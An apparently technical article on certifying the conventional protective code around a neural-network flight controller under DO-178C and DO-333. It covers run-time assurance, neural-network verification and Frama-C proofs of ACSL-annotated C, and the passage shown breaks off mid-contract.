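# Proving the conventional monitor code around a learned controller in aircraft: what DO-333 credit covers and where it stops

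## Certified aircraft software and the protective code around a learned controller

Civil aviation authorities approve software only as part of an aircraft or engine, using evidence that its developers gather. The main guidance on what to gather is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. A supplement, DO-333 (ED-216 in Europe), lets formal methods, meaning mathematical proof about software, replace some of the testing. Both documents assume that people write down what each piece of code must do and then check that it does. This assumption doesn't fit a neural network, which gets its behaviour from training, because nobody writes down what each of its parameters is for.

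Designers who want a network to steer an aircraft therefore put conventional code around it. The network outputs a command, and a few hundred lines of C can override it. Suppose the applicant, the company seeking approval, offers to prove those lines correct instead of testing them. The proof itself would show that each C function does what its written requirement states for every input the requirement allows, which no test campaign can show. That is still far short of showing that the aircraft is safe, and most of the difficulty lies in getting from correct functions to a safe aircraft.

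### The protective layer

In each cycle of the flight computer, input checks discard sensor readings that are missing or impossible. The learned controller, a network that is fixed after training, turns the remaining readings into a command, such as a bank angle. The monitor receives the same readings and the command, and computes whether the aircraft is within its safe envelope, the set of states in which the network may act. If it is, a switch passes the network's command to the control surfaces. If not, the switch connects the recovery function, a conventional controller that performs a simple, dependable manoeuvre such as levelling the wings and climbing. Some designs replace the switch with a limiter, which trims the command instead of discarding it. The input checks, monitor, switch or limiter, and recovery function make up the protective layer.

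Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a function that takes the aircraft's state x and the desired command u_des, and returns the command u_act that reaches the actuators. The function must keep the state within the safety constraints and, as far as they allow, keep u_act close to u_des. It does not use the network's internals, so verifying the layer gets no harder as the network grows, and nobody has to repeat the work when the network changes. Hobbs and colleagues intend the layer to raise confidence in a system, and caution that it does not excuse having no confidence in the primary controller.

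The primary controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. This military case is no guide to civil approval, but designers now propose the same architecture for neural networks.

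### From system requirements to executable object code

A simpler example from Hobbs and colleagues illustrates the certification chain. Two aircraft fly in formation at the same altitude, and the wingman must never come within 30 metres of the leader. Suppose a neural network flies the wingman.

DO-178C sets objectives for four development processes without prescribing a way of working. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes the processes in order. The requirements process turns system requirements into high-level requirements. The design process turns those into low-level requirements and a software architecture, the coding process produces source code, and the integration process loads the compiled program onto the aircraft's computer. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* defines high-level requirements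 as describing the behaviour of the complete software on its target computer, whatever its internal structure, and low-level requirements as describing each component in enough detail to code from. At every step, somebody compares the output with the input.

The checks in this table follow the life-cycle diagram in *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013). The wingman entries are invented for illustration, and dx and dy are the differences in position in metres.

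| Item | Wingman example | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements | The aircraft never come within 30 m of each other | Made by the system safety process, outside DO-178C |
| High-level requirements | The software engages the recovery function whenever computed separation falls below 30 m | Compliance with and traceability to system requirements; accuracy, consistency, verifiability, fit with the target computer |
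| Low-level requirements and architecture | The function `separation_ok` returns 1 if dx² + dy² ≥ 900, otherwise 0 | The same kinds of check, now against the high-level requirements; for the architecture, also the integrity of the partitions that keep software parts apart |
| Source code | The C text of `separation_ok` | Compliance with the low-level requirements and the architecture; traceability; conformance to coding standards |
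| Executable object code | The compiled program | Compliance and robustness, against both high-level and low-level requirements |

Developers check requirements, architecture and source code by review (a qualitative judgement by a reader) and analysis (an assessment that someone else can repeat). They check the executable with tests, which they must derive from the requirements, not from the code.

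Moy and Ledinot describe compliance as verification within the nominal range of inputs and robustness as verification outside it, where the usual concerns are overflow, uninitialised data and out-of-bounds array accesses. The function above shows why robustness matters. It could return 1 if the squared distance is at least 900 and 0 otherwise, or return 0 if the squared distance is below 900 and 1 otherwise. The two versions behave identically on ordinary numbers, but they differ if a failed sensor delivers "not a number", the floating-point value for an undefined result, and the input checks miss it. Any ordering comparison with that value is false, so the first version returns 0 and the recovery function takes over, while the second returns 1 and leaves the network in command without a valid position for the leader.

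Developers must also show that they have verified enough. For tests, they use coverage analysis to show that every requirement has a test and that the tests together exercise the structure of the code.

### How the assurance level scales the work

How much of this an applicant owes depends on the design assurance level, or DAL, which the system safety process assigns from the worst consequence of a failure. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives these totals:

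| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

Among the levels that have objectives, the number of objectives rises most from Level D to Level C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At Level D, that argument runs from system requirements through high-level requirements to the executable. Level C adds low-level requirements and architecture, which explains the increase. A proof that a function written in C meets its low-level requirement therefore replaces no required test at Level D. Above Level C, the number of objectives changes little, but individual objectives become more demanding. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* explains that,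 under the previous edition, Level B required tests that make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and Level A required further tests of the separate conditions inside each decision. Code that must prevent a network from causing a crash would presumably be assigned one of the highest levels.

Each failure condition also has a tolerable rate, which is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic one. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives one derivation. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, there are 100 such conditions. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must have a rate of about 1/(10⁷ × 100), or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby then points out that the levels correspond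 to failure rates, yet the objectives all concern correctness and higher levels only require more of them, so it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour.

The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance but does not require it. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level, and cannot use DO-333 as a stand-alone document. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in its counterpart, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and requires any alternative to give an equivalent level of software safety. The framework is still changing slightly. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2026) lists a successor circular, tied to a new supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software.

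### What counts as a formal method

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. A model is formal if its notation has an unambiguous, mathematically defined syntax and meaning. C code can serve as a formal model if each construct has an exactly defined meaning. The analysis must be sound. Brown and colleagues, who helped draft DO-333, explain this as never asserting that a property is true when it may not be. A sound tool may still raise a false alarm or fail to reach an answer.

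Formal proof is attractive because exhaustive testing can be impractical even for a function with two inputs. If dx and dy are 32-bit floating-point values, `separation_ok` has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. In general, no finite set of tests can establish that software meets a requirement containing "always" or "never".

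DO-333 recognises three kinds of formal analysis:

- Deductive methods establish a property by mathematical argument, usually with a theorem-proving tool. For `separation_ok`, an engineer writes the requirement as a logical formula, and the tool tries to prove that the code satisfies it for every permitted dx and dy. Finding a proof can be hard, sometimes impossible; checking a finished one is usually trivial.
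- Model checking explores all the behaviours of a model. It suits the logic of the switch, where it might turn up a sequence of events that leaves neither controller connected, and it would print that sequence as a counterexample. On a large enough model it runs out of capacity.
- Abstract interpretation computes a deliberately cautious summary of what a program can do. Given that dx and dy lie within 10,000 metres either way, it can infer that dx² + dy² never exceeds 2 × 10⁸ and so cannot overflow. Nobody has to write a contract for each function, but the caution can produce false alarms.

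The choice among DO-333's three classes of formal method (deductive methods, model checking and abstract interpretation) depends more on the property being proved than on the aircraft. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, from a study by Boeing and Rockwell Collins, illustrates all three on a single dual-channel flight guidance system. Deductive methods are the natural choice for a monitor written in C, with its thresholds and comparisons.

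### Verification and validation

Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements, and validation determines whether those requirements are right for the system's purpose. As it stands, the wingman example would pass verification but fail validation.

Put the wingman 31 metres from the leader and closing at 20 metres per second. The function computes 961, which is more than 900, and returns 1. The code is correct and a proof of it would go through. The network keeps control, and a twentieth of a second later the aircraft are inside the limit, with no manoeuvre available that could have prevented it. Hobbs and colleagues use this situation to separate two sets of states. The constraint set C_A holds every state that satisfies the rule now. A safe set C_S is a part of C_A that the aircraft, under a given controller, never leaves once inside:

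x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⟹ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

The monitor should have checked whether the state was in a safe set, which depends on closing speed and on how hard the recovery function can turn. The low-level requirement describes the constraint set instead. Neither the C code nor its proof would reveal the mistake, because the code is written to meet that requirement and the proof shows only that it does.

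DO-178C deliberately leaves this question largely to others. Safety analysis works down from the aircraft through systems and subsystems to components whose internals it does not examine, which developers then only have to build correctly. Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, calls such components widgets and counts software among them. Holloway and Graydon reach a similar finding from the text of the guidance, whose argument they say places "foundational reliance" on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. Formal proof does not settle the question either. Developers sometimes add "derived" requirements during design, and Brown and colleagues state that formal methods cannot show that such a requirement is correctly defined or has a reason to exist, so these points have to be checked by review.

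This would matter less if bad requirements were rare, but Rushby attributes most software errors to them. The same paper offers an answer to the puzzle about rates, building on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others. Software is correct if it meets its requirements, and perfect if it meets the requirements it should have had, in which case it never suffers a safety failure. More assurance raises the probability that the software is perfect, and this in turn supports a lower estimate of its failure rate. For the monitor, one can simplify this to

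P(perfect) = P(requirements right) × P(code correct, given right requirements)

A proof can raise the second factor to nearly 1, but if there is a one in twenty chance that the safe envelope is wrong, the product cannot exceed 0.95.

An applicant who wants to get from a proof to an approved aircraft has to join these links:

1. The reason for having a protective layer, which is that the network cannot meet DO-178C's objectives in the ordinary way.
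2. A contract that states the low-level requirement of each C function, and a proof that the code meets it.
3. Certification credit, the authority's acceptance of that proof in place of tests, and a process that an aircraft maker can afford to run.
4. Property preservation, the showing that what holds of the source code also holds of the executable object code.
5. An account of which parts of the layer the proof covers, from the input checks to the recovery function, and what evidence stands behind the rest.
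6. A validated safe envelope, so that a correct monitor trips while recovery is still possible.
7. A claim about the whole aircraft, including how much assurance the network itself still needs.

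## Why a neural network does not fit the same rules

On board an aircraft, a neural network consists of a short program and a long list of numbers. The program, called the inference code, multiplies and adds. The numbers, called weights, come from training and determine the network's output for each input. Engineers can specify the inference code and prove it correct like any other C code, but the weights cause almost all the difficulty in meeting DO-178C.

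### What a proof of the inference code covers

In one common kind of network, each artificial neuron i in a layer computes

yᵢ = max(0, wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ)

where the x's are the outputs of the previous layer, and the w's and bᵢ are weights. In C, a layer takes two nested loops and a comparison with zero. Its contract would require the output array to hold these values to within a given rounding error, and the loops never to read outside their arrays. Bounding the rounding error would take some effort, but the proof would otherwise be fairly ordinary.

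The proof would also hold for almost any weights, as long as they are small enough not to cause overflow. If somebody replaced the wingman's weights with those of a network trained to ram the leader, the code would still meet its contract, and the aircraft would collide. The proof establishes only that the computer evaluates the network as defined, not that the network's answers are any good. This is still useful, because errors can arise when a network is moved to an aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that engineers train networks on powerful machines, with software that may not suit an aircraft, and that the move to a small flight computer can introduce subtle discrepancies.

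Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, propose training the network at system level and giving it to the software team as its low-level requirements. A trained network is a list of simple arithmetic operations, so a programmer can write source code directly from it, perhaps with an additional written specification for the matrix library. The source code can then comply with its low-level requirements in the usual way, and a proof could presumably earn credit for that step. However, DO-178C also requires the low-level requirements to comply with the high-level ones, so someone has to show that thousands of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them satisfy a written statement of what the software must do.

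### The objectives that the weights fail

DO-178C requires developers to trace each low-level requirement to the high-level requirement it serves. In `separation_ok`, a reviewer can trace the number 900 to the 30-metre rule, because it is 30 squared. Nobody can trace a weight this way, because the training algorithm adjusts all the weights together until the answers improve, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map individual values to functions. The same problem prevents developers from meeting a second objective, which is to identify any derived requirements and report them to the safety assessment. Developers who don't know what a weight is for can't pick out the behaviour that has no requirement behind it.

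Structural coverage is too easy to achieve on a neural network. It is meant to find code that the requirements-based tests never reach, since such code may do something nobody asked for. But every input to a network passes through every loop. A single line of code compares each neuron's sum with zero, and both outcomes are covered as soon as one sum is positive and another is negative. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100% coverage, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input did so. The applicant can therefore meet the objective, but any unintended behaviour is in the weights, which structural coverage does not measure. Researchers have proposed other measures, such as counting which neurons the tests activate, but have not yet established what a given score is worth at each assurance level.

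Dmitriev and colleagues decided against classifying the weights as configuration data in their proposal. DO-178C calls such data a parameter data item, a file that changes the software's behaviour without changing the executable. The applicant must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is practical for a small table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible for a large network.

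The lack of a complete specification is harder to overcome, particularly when the input is a camera image. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a network that finds airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. Each image has 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers. One requirement is that the network recognise a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high in the image. People can understand this requirement, but no one has a formula that determines which combinations of 49,152 numbers contain a sign, so a theorem prover has no formal statement of the requirement to prove. The other main requirement is an average precision above 95%, a statistical target that allows for wrong answers.

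The industry has recognised these problems for some time. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assesses whether existing standards are compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concludes that traditional methods are not enough on their own.

### Proving properties of the weights

Engineers can write formulas about the inputs and outputs of some networks that do not process images. The best-known example comes from the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the planned successor to the system that now issues climb and descend advisories to airline pilots when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. Its designers computed the best advice in advance for a huge number of encounters and stored the results in a table. The table was too large for aircraft computers,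 so researchers trained networks to imitate it. The usual test set has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network receives five numbers describing the encounter and returns five scores, one for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

A useful property of such a network has the form "for every input in this range, the output satisfies this inequality". One example is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, proved properties of this kind. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first solver of its type designed for deep networks, and its developers applied it to ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Each neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed that choice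 for every neuron, the whole network is linear and the property is easy to check. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of choices, so the solver must rule out most of them without examining each one.

The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still uses the ten properties as a benchmark. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The time limit is now 116 seconds per problem.

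The best tools today work mainly by calculating guaranteed upper and lower bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, from a given range for each input through to the output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tools split the problem into smaller cases and try again. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, and the 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

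These results don't transfer directly to an aircraft. The people who proposed the benchmarks also chose the properties, and for images the property is usually local, meaning that no image within a small distance of a given photograph changes the network's answer. Such a proof covers only images close to that photograph, and it doesn't supply the missing definition of a sign. Even these local properties can be hard to prove. In one group of problems, the network classified 83.54% of test images correctly, but the verifier could guarantee a correct and stable answer for only 66.04%.

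For networks that control something, the properties can be closer to what an engineer wants. One benchmark asks for a proof that the controller of a simplified four-rotor drone is stable within a given region of states. But the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with another small network trained to approximate them, so the proof applies to that approximation, and how well it matches a real drone must be established separately.

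A certification authority would also want to know whether to trust the tool. DO-333 accepts only sound analyses. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

Rounding can also make the running code behave differently from the network that was verified. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods implicitly assume exact real numbers, while a computer rounds after each operation. If the exact answer is close to the boundary of a property, the computed answer can fall on the other side. A proof of the inference code could help by bounding the rounding error. If the bound were 0.001, for example, engineers could use the network verifier to prove the property with a margin of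 0.001. The two proofs together would then cover what the source code computes.

### Safety nets: a table as the specification

The ten ACAS Xu properties are only a partial specification, since a network could satisfy all of them and still give poor advice in encounters they don't cover. The original table, however, contains an answer for every encounter it lists. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use it as a complete specification in an August 2026 study.

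Their method, called a safety net, stores corrections for the network's mistakes. Engineers first train a network on every entry in the table. Overfitting, normally a fault, does no harm here because the network only has to memorise a known list. They then run the network on every entry and save the correct advisory wherever it gets one wrong. In flight, the software first looks for the current encounter among these exceptions. If it finds a match, it returns the stored advisory; otherwise it runs the network. The combination agrees with the table at every listed point, however poor the network is, but a worse network needs a longer list of exceptions.

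The study covers two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries (grid points) | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks reproduce | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions to store (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
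| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need. HCAS needs about 1/860 of that memory and VCAS about 1/18, so both would fit on a current flight management computer with 512 MB. Speed is not an obstacle either, since the system needs one answer per second and computing one takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation.

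The comparison with the 4 GiB table makes the method look better than it should, though, because that table covers a much larger problem. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the standard for the real system covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. A plain array with one byte per grid point, enough to record which advisory to give, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the exceptions would reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. A better test would use a full-sized table, which they estimate at roughly a billion grid points for the part of ACAS Xu that corresponds to a single HCAS network. They present their results as a demonstration on a reduced problem and warn against treating them as size estimates for the certified system.

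The 100% agreement is guaranteed only at the grid points, and aircraft also fly between them. In HCAS, the grid points are 9 degrees apart in angle and, at long range, 8,000 feet apart in distance. The safety net returns the advisory for the grid point nearest the actual encounter. The original system instead interpolates between the scores of neighbouring points, so the two can disagree between grid points.

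Network verification can help with this. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that divided the space of encounters into 304,000 boxes. Verification tools tried to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box, and the safety net stored the table's entries for the boxes where they failed. That guarantee also covers the points between the table's entries. However, the study considered only one value for the time to closest approach and one pair of speeds.

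Agreement at the grid points must also hold on the flight computer. If two advisories have almost equal scores, adding the terms in a different order could reverse their ranking. Engineers would have to repeat the comparison with the flight software or show that the inference code reproduces the original results exactly. Somebody still has to validate the table, because a safety net would reproduce any wrong entries in it.

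### A network at Level D, and the trouble above it

For camera images, there is no table to fall back on. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, used their sign detector to find out how far an applicant could get without one. They imagined three uses for the same network. In the first, it reads signs out to a pilot, who can still see them, so a failure has only minor effects and Level D is enough. In the second, it warns the pilot about a "do not enter" sign and brakes if the pilot does not react, which requires Level C. In the third, it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself, which requires Level A or B.

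The team built the first version using 500 flight simulator images from four airports and about 50 images from cockpit videos on YouTube. Because the written requirements could not define a sign completely, the team counted the training images as part of the high-level requirements. Reviewers checked the images for accuracy and consistency, as they would a written requirement. Average precision was above 99% on the combined simulated and real test images. In poor light or visibility, the network passed a test if it either detected the sign correctly or reported nothing.

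Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet all the DO-178C objectives at Level D. In their scheme the network is the low-level requirements, and Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so the objectives that weights fail don't apply. What remains is mostly testing against the high-level requirements, and their tests were small because the aim was to demonstrate the process. Even if a network got 50 out of 50 independent real images right, its true error rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be tolerable for a system that reads signs aloud, but it is far above the failure rates expected at Level A.

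Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a similar case that the FAA worked through with Collins Aerospace. The company's small neural network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is at Level D. Collins submitted the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could show compliance.

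At Level C, the objectives for low-level requirements apply again. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to meet them by adding a second network. The two networks differ in design and programming language, and different people trained them on images from different flight simulators. A conventional monitor compares their outputs and marks the result as invalid if they disagree about the sign's type or position.

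The team examined 23 objectives that Level C adds. They met 14 directly and covered four, on testing the executable, by testing the network model instead. For the remaining five, they argued that the architecture makes up for the missing evidence. These include traceability and structural coverage, which had been a problem from the start. The second network makes an error in either set of weights less likely to get through, but it doesn't make the weights traceable.

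How much the comparison reduces the risk of an undetected error depends on whether the two networks make the same mistakes. Training them on different images helps, but fog or glare could make both fail at once, and if they agree on a wrong answer, it passes the comparison. The monitor is also quite lenient. It accepts two positions if the overlap between their outlines is at least 32% of the total area they cover, so two outlines of equal size can pass with slightly less than half of each overlapping. The team chose this threshold to make the system give an answer more than 95% of the time, and did not derive it from a limit on dangerous errors.

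They left the self-taxiing version, at Level A or B, for future work. No agreed standard of evidence exists for a network at these levels, and EASA has indicated that it will not accept networks at these levels at first. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written at NASA to inform the FAA, lists many kinds of evidence that an applicant could gather about a network, from the quality of its training data to formal analysis of its behaviour. It expressly leaves open how much evidence would be enough for a given level of criticality.

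## How C code is proved against an ACSL contract

Unlike a network's weights, every function in the protective layer can have a written requirement, which a deductive proof needs as its starting point. Take the limiter. Suppose the network commands a pitch angle in degrees, and the low-level requirement is that the command sent on to the control surfaces must lie between −15 and +15. A programmer might write this:

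```c
#define LIM 15.0f

/*@ assigns \nothing;
    ensures -LIM <= \result <= LIM;
*/
float limit_pitch(float cmd)
{
    float r = cmd;
    if (cmd > LIM)  r = LIM;
    if (cmd < -LIM) r = -LIM;
    return r;
}
```

The comment above the function is its contract, written in ACSL, the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language. Compilers ignore ACSL because it is written inside C comments. An `ensures` clause gives a postcondition, which must be true when the function returns, and `\result` stands for the returned value. The clause `assigns \nothing` means the function changes no memory that outlives the call. A `requires` clause would add a precondition for the caller to meet. This contract has none, so the postcondition must hold for every possible `cmd`.

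The contract is too weak, since a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy it. It is enough for a first proof, though.

### Working backwards from the postcondition

Tony Hoare introduced the notation for such proofs in 1969. A Hoare triple {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before statement S runs, Q holds afterwards. For example, {x + 1 > 0} x = x + 1 {x > 0} is a true triple. Edsger Dijkstra made a calculation out of this. The weakest precondition wp(S, Q) is the least demanding condition that guarantees Q after S. Three rules cover the limiter:

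- Assignment: wp(x = e, Q) is Q with e in place of every x.
- Sequence: wp(S₁; S₂, Q) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, Q)), so the calculation runs from the last statement to the first.
- Branch: wp(if (b) S₁ else S₂, Q) = (b ⇒ wp(S₁, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(S₂, Q)). If there is no "else", S₂ does nothing and wp(S₂, Q) is simply Q.

To prove that a function with precondition P meets its contract, one calculates the weakest precondition W of the whole body and shows that P implies W.

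For the limiter, Q is −LIM ≤ r ≤ LIM. Going backwards through the second `if` gives

(cmd < −LIM ⇒ −LIM ≤ −LIM ≤ LIM) ∧ (¬(cmd < −LIM) ⇒ −LIM ≤ r ≤ LIM)

The left half is true because LIM is 15, which leaves the right half. The first `if` works the same way. On the branch that sets r to LIM, the condition becomes −LIM ≤ LIM ≤ LIM, which is also true, and the other branch leaves

¬(cmd > LIM) ∧ ¬(cmd < −LIM) ⇒ −LIM ≤ r ≤ LIM

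Finally, the assignment r = cmd puts cmd in place of r:

W: ¬(cmd > LIM) ∧ ¬(cmd < −LIM) ⇒ −LIM ≤ cmd ≤ LIM

A real number that is not above 15 is at most 15, and one that is not below −15 is at least −15, so W is true for every real number. This completes the proof.

### From annotated C to a theorem prover

Frama-C, an open-source platform for analysing C programs, automates this calculation with its WP plug-in. *WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. WP first builds a graph of the function's statements and the annotations to prove. It then calculates weakest preconditions over this graph and outputs verification conditions, formulas that together imply that the code meets the contract. Finally, a built-in simplifier called Qed proves the easy conditions, and WP sends the rest to an external solver, by default Alt-Ergo, with a limit of two seconds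 each. For the limiter, the condition from the `ensures` clause is P ⇒ W, where P is "true".

Each kind of clause produces a set number of conditions:

| ACSL clause | Meaning | Verification conditions |
|---|---|---|
| `requires` | What the caller must guarantee | 1 at each call |
| `ensures` | What holds on return | 1 |
| `assigns` | What memory the function may change | 1 per location assigned |
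| `complete behaviors` | The listed cases cover every permitted input | 1 |
| `disjoint behaviors` | No two cases apply at once | 1 |
| `loop invariant` | What holds before the loop and after every pass | 2 |
| `loop variant` | An integer that falls with every pass, so that the loop ends | 2 |

If WP applied the branch rule literally, the formula would double in size at every `if`, because both halves contain everything that comes after the branch. Twenty successive `if` statements, which is not many for a monitor, would make it about a million times larger. WP avoids this by giving each variable a new name on each branch and joining the names afterwards, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of statements.

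By default, WP also assumes that the program never commits a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or writing through an invalid pointer. Baudin and colleagues illustrate this with a function that swaps two integers through pointers. WP proves its postconditions without any information about where the pointers point, and prints the warning "Missing RTE guards". The option `-wp-rte` calls another plug-in, RTE, to insert an assertion before each risky operation, and WP then has to prove these assertions too. Given a precondition that both pointers are valid, WP proves all ten goals for the swap function, four of which concern memory access.

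The guards also matter for integers. Herrmann, Signoles and Blanchard (2026) explain in *RTE Runtime Error Annotation Generation* that adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined in C, even though most processors return a large negative number without reporting an error. By default, WP treats signed addition as exact, so its results are trustworthy only if the overflow guards also hold.

### How a NaN gets through

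The hand proof treated `cmd` as a real number, but on the aircraft it is a floating-point value. Under IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors follow, a floating-point value can also be an infinity or a NaN ("not a number"), the value that one version of `separation_ok` failed to catch. A network could output a NaN if its sums overflowed to infinity and it subtracted one infinity from another, or if a NaN from a failed sensor passed through its multiplications.

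The limiter has the same weakness. Both of its comparisons are false for a NaN, so it skips both `if` statements and returns the NaN. W is also false when `cmd` is a NaN, because both conditions on the left of the arrow are true and the range on the right is false. The function limits infinities correctly, returning 15 or −15. For IEEE floating-point numbers, the weakest precondition is therefore "cmd is not a NaN", and a contract without that precondition cannot be proved.

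Whether an engineer discovers this depends on WP's arithmetic model. Baudin and colleagues describe two for floating-point code. One, the Real model, replaces floating-point operations with exact operations on real numbers, and they call it "completely unsound". Under this model, the limiter's proof succeeds, as it did by hand. Adding `ensures \is_finite(\result)` to the contract would not help, because the Real model makes WP replace `\is_finite` with "true" and `\is_NaN` with "false", as Frama-C's source code shows. WP would therefore prove that the result is finite even though the function can return a NaN.

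The Float model follows the IEEE rules, including rounding. It is part of the default setting, `Typed+var+int+float`, so engineers make this mistake only if they select the Real model themselves. One reason to select it is that automated provers still have very little support for the Float model, as Baudin and colleagues concede. For example, in *floating-point support is somwhat incomplete*, a bug report on an older release, florian (2019) took x between 0 and 100, set y to x + 1, and could not get WP to prove that y was at least 1.

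A failed proof under the Float model may therefore mean that the code has a bug or that the prover is too weak. WP can request a counterexample from some solvers, but it may not correspond to a real failure. Another option is to check the floating-point functions with a tool from the CPROVER family, such as the model checker CBMC. These tools analyze IEEE values bit by bit, according to CPROVER's *Floating Point*. For this limiter, exhaustive testing would be enough. Its single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the machine that needed 600 years for `separation_ok` would finish in under five seconds. About one in 256 of those values is a NaN, so exhaustive testing would cover inputs that a tester who picks plausible pitch angles would never try.

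The option `-wp-rte` probably wouldn't catch the error either. In one of Frama-C's regression tests, RTE adds `\is_finite` guards for an oversized constant and for the results of a division and an addition, but not where the program only reads a variable. The limiter only compares and copies `cmd`, so it has no operation of the kind these guards check. The guards would be more useful in the network's inference code, where the NaN arises, provided that code is part of the analysis.

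### The corrected limiter

The simplest repair is to leave the code alone and add `requires !\is_NaN(cmd)`. The proof then succeeds under the IEEE rules, but the proof of the caller has to show that the network never outputs a NaN. That may be possible for small weights and bounded inputs. The precondition would also make the protective layer depend on a property of the network, which the layer is meant to avoid.

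Another repair is to rearrange the comparisons so that the function returns `cmd` if it lies between −LIM and LIM, LIM if it is above, and −LIM otherwise. This meets the original contract for every input, but a NaN now produces −15 degrees, the steepest nose-down command the limiter allows. The proof is valid, but the requirement does not specify what should happen when there is no usable command.

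It is better to detect and report the bad value so that the switch can engage the recovery function. In its documentation for the Polyspace code checker, MathWorks also recommends testing values with C's `isfinite` before passing them to functions that are not designed to handle infinities or NaNs.

```c
#include <math.h>

/*@ requires \valid(out);
    assigns *out;
    ensures \is_finite(*out);
    behavior above:
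      assumes \is_finite(cmd) && cmd > LIM;
      ensures \result == 1 && *out == LIM;
    behavior below:
      assumes \is_finite(cmd) && cmd < -LIM;
      ensures \result == 1 && *out == -LIM;
    behavior inside:
      assumes \is_finite(cmd) && -LIM <= cmd <= LIM;
      ensures \result == 1 && *out == cmd;
    behavior invalid:
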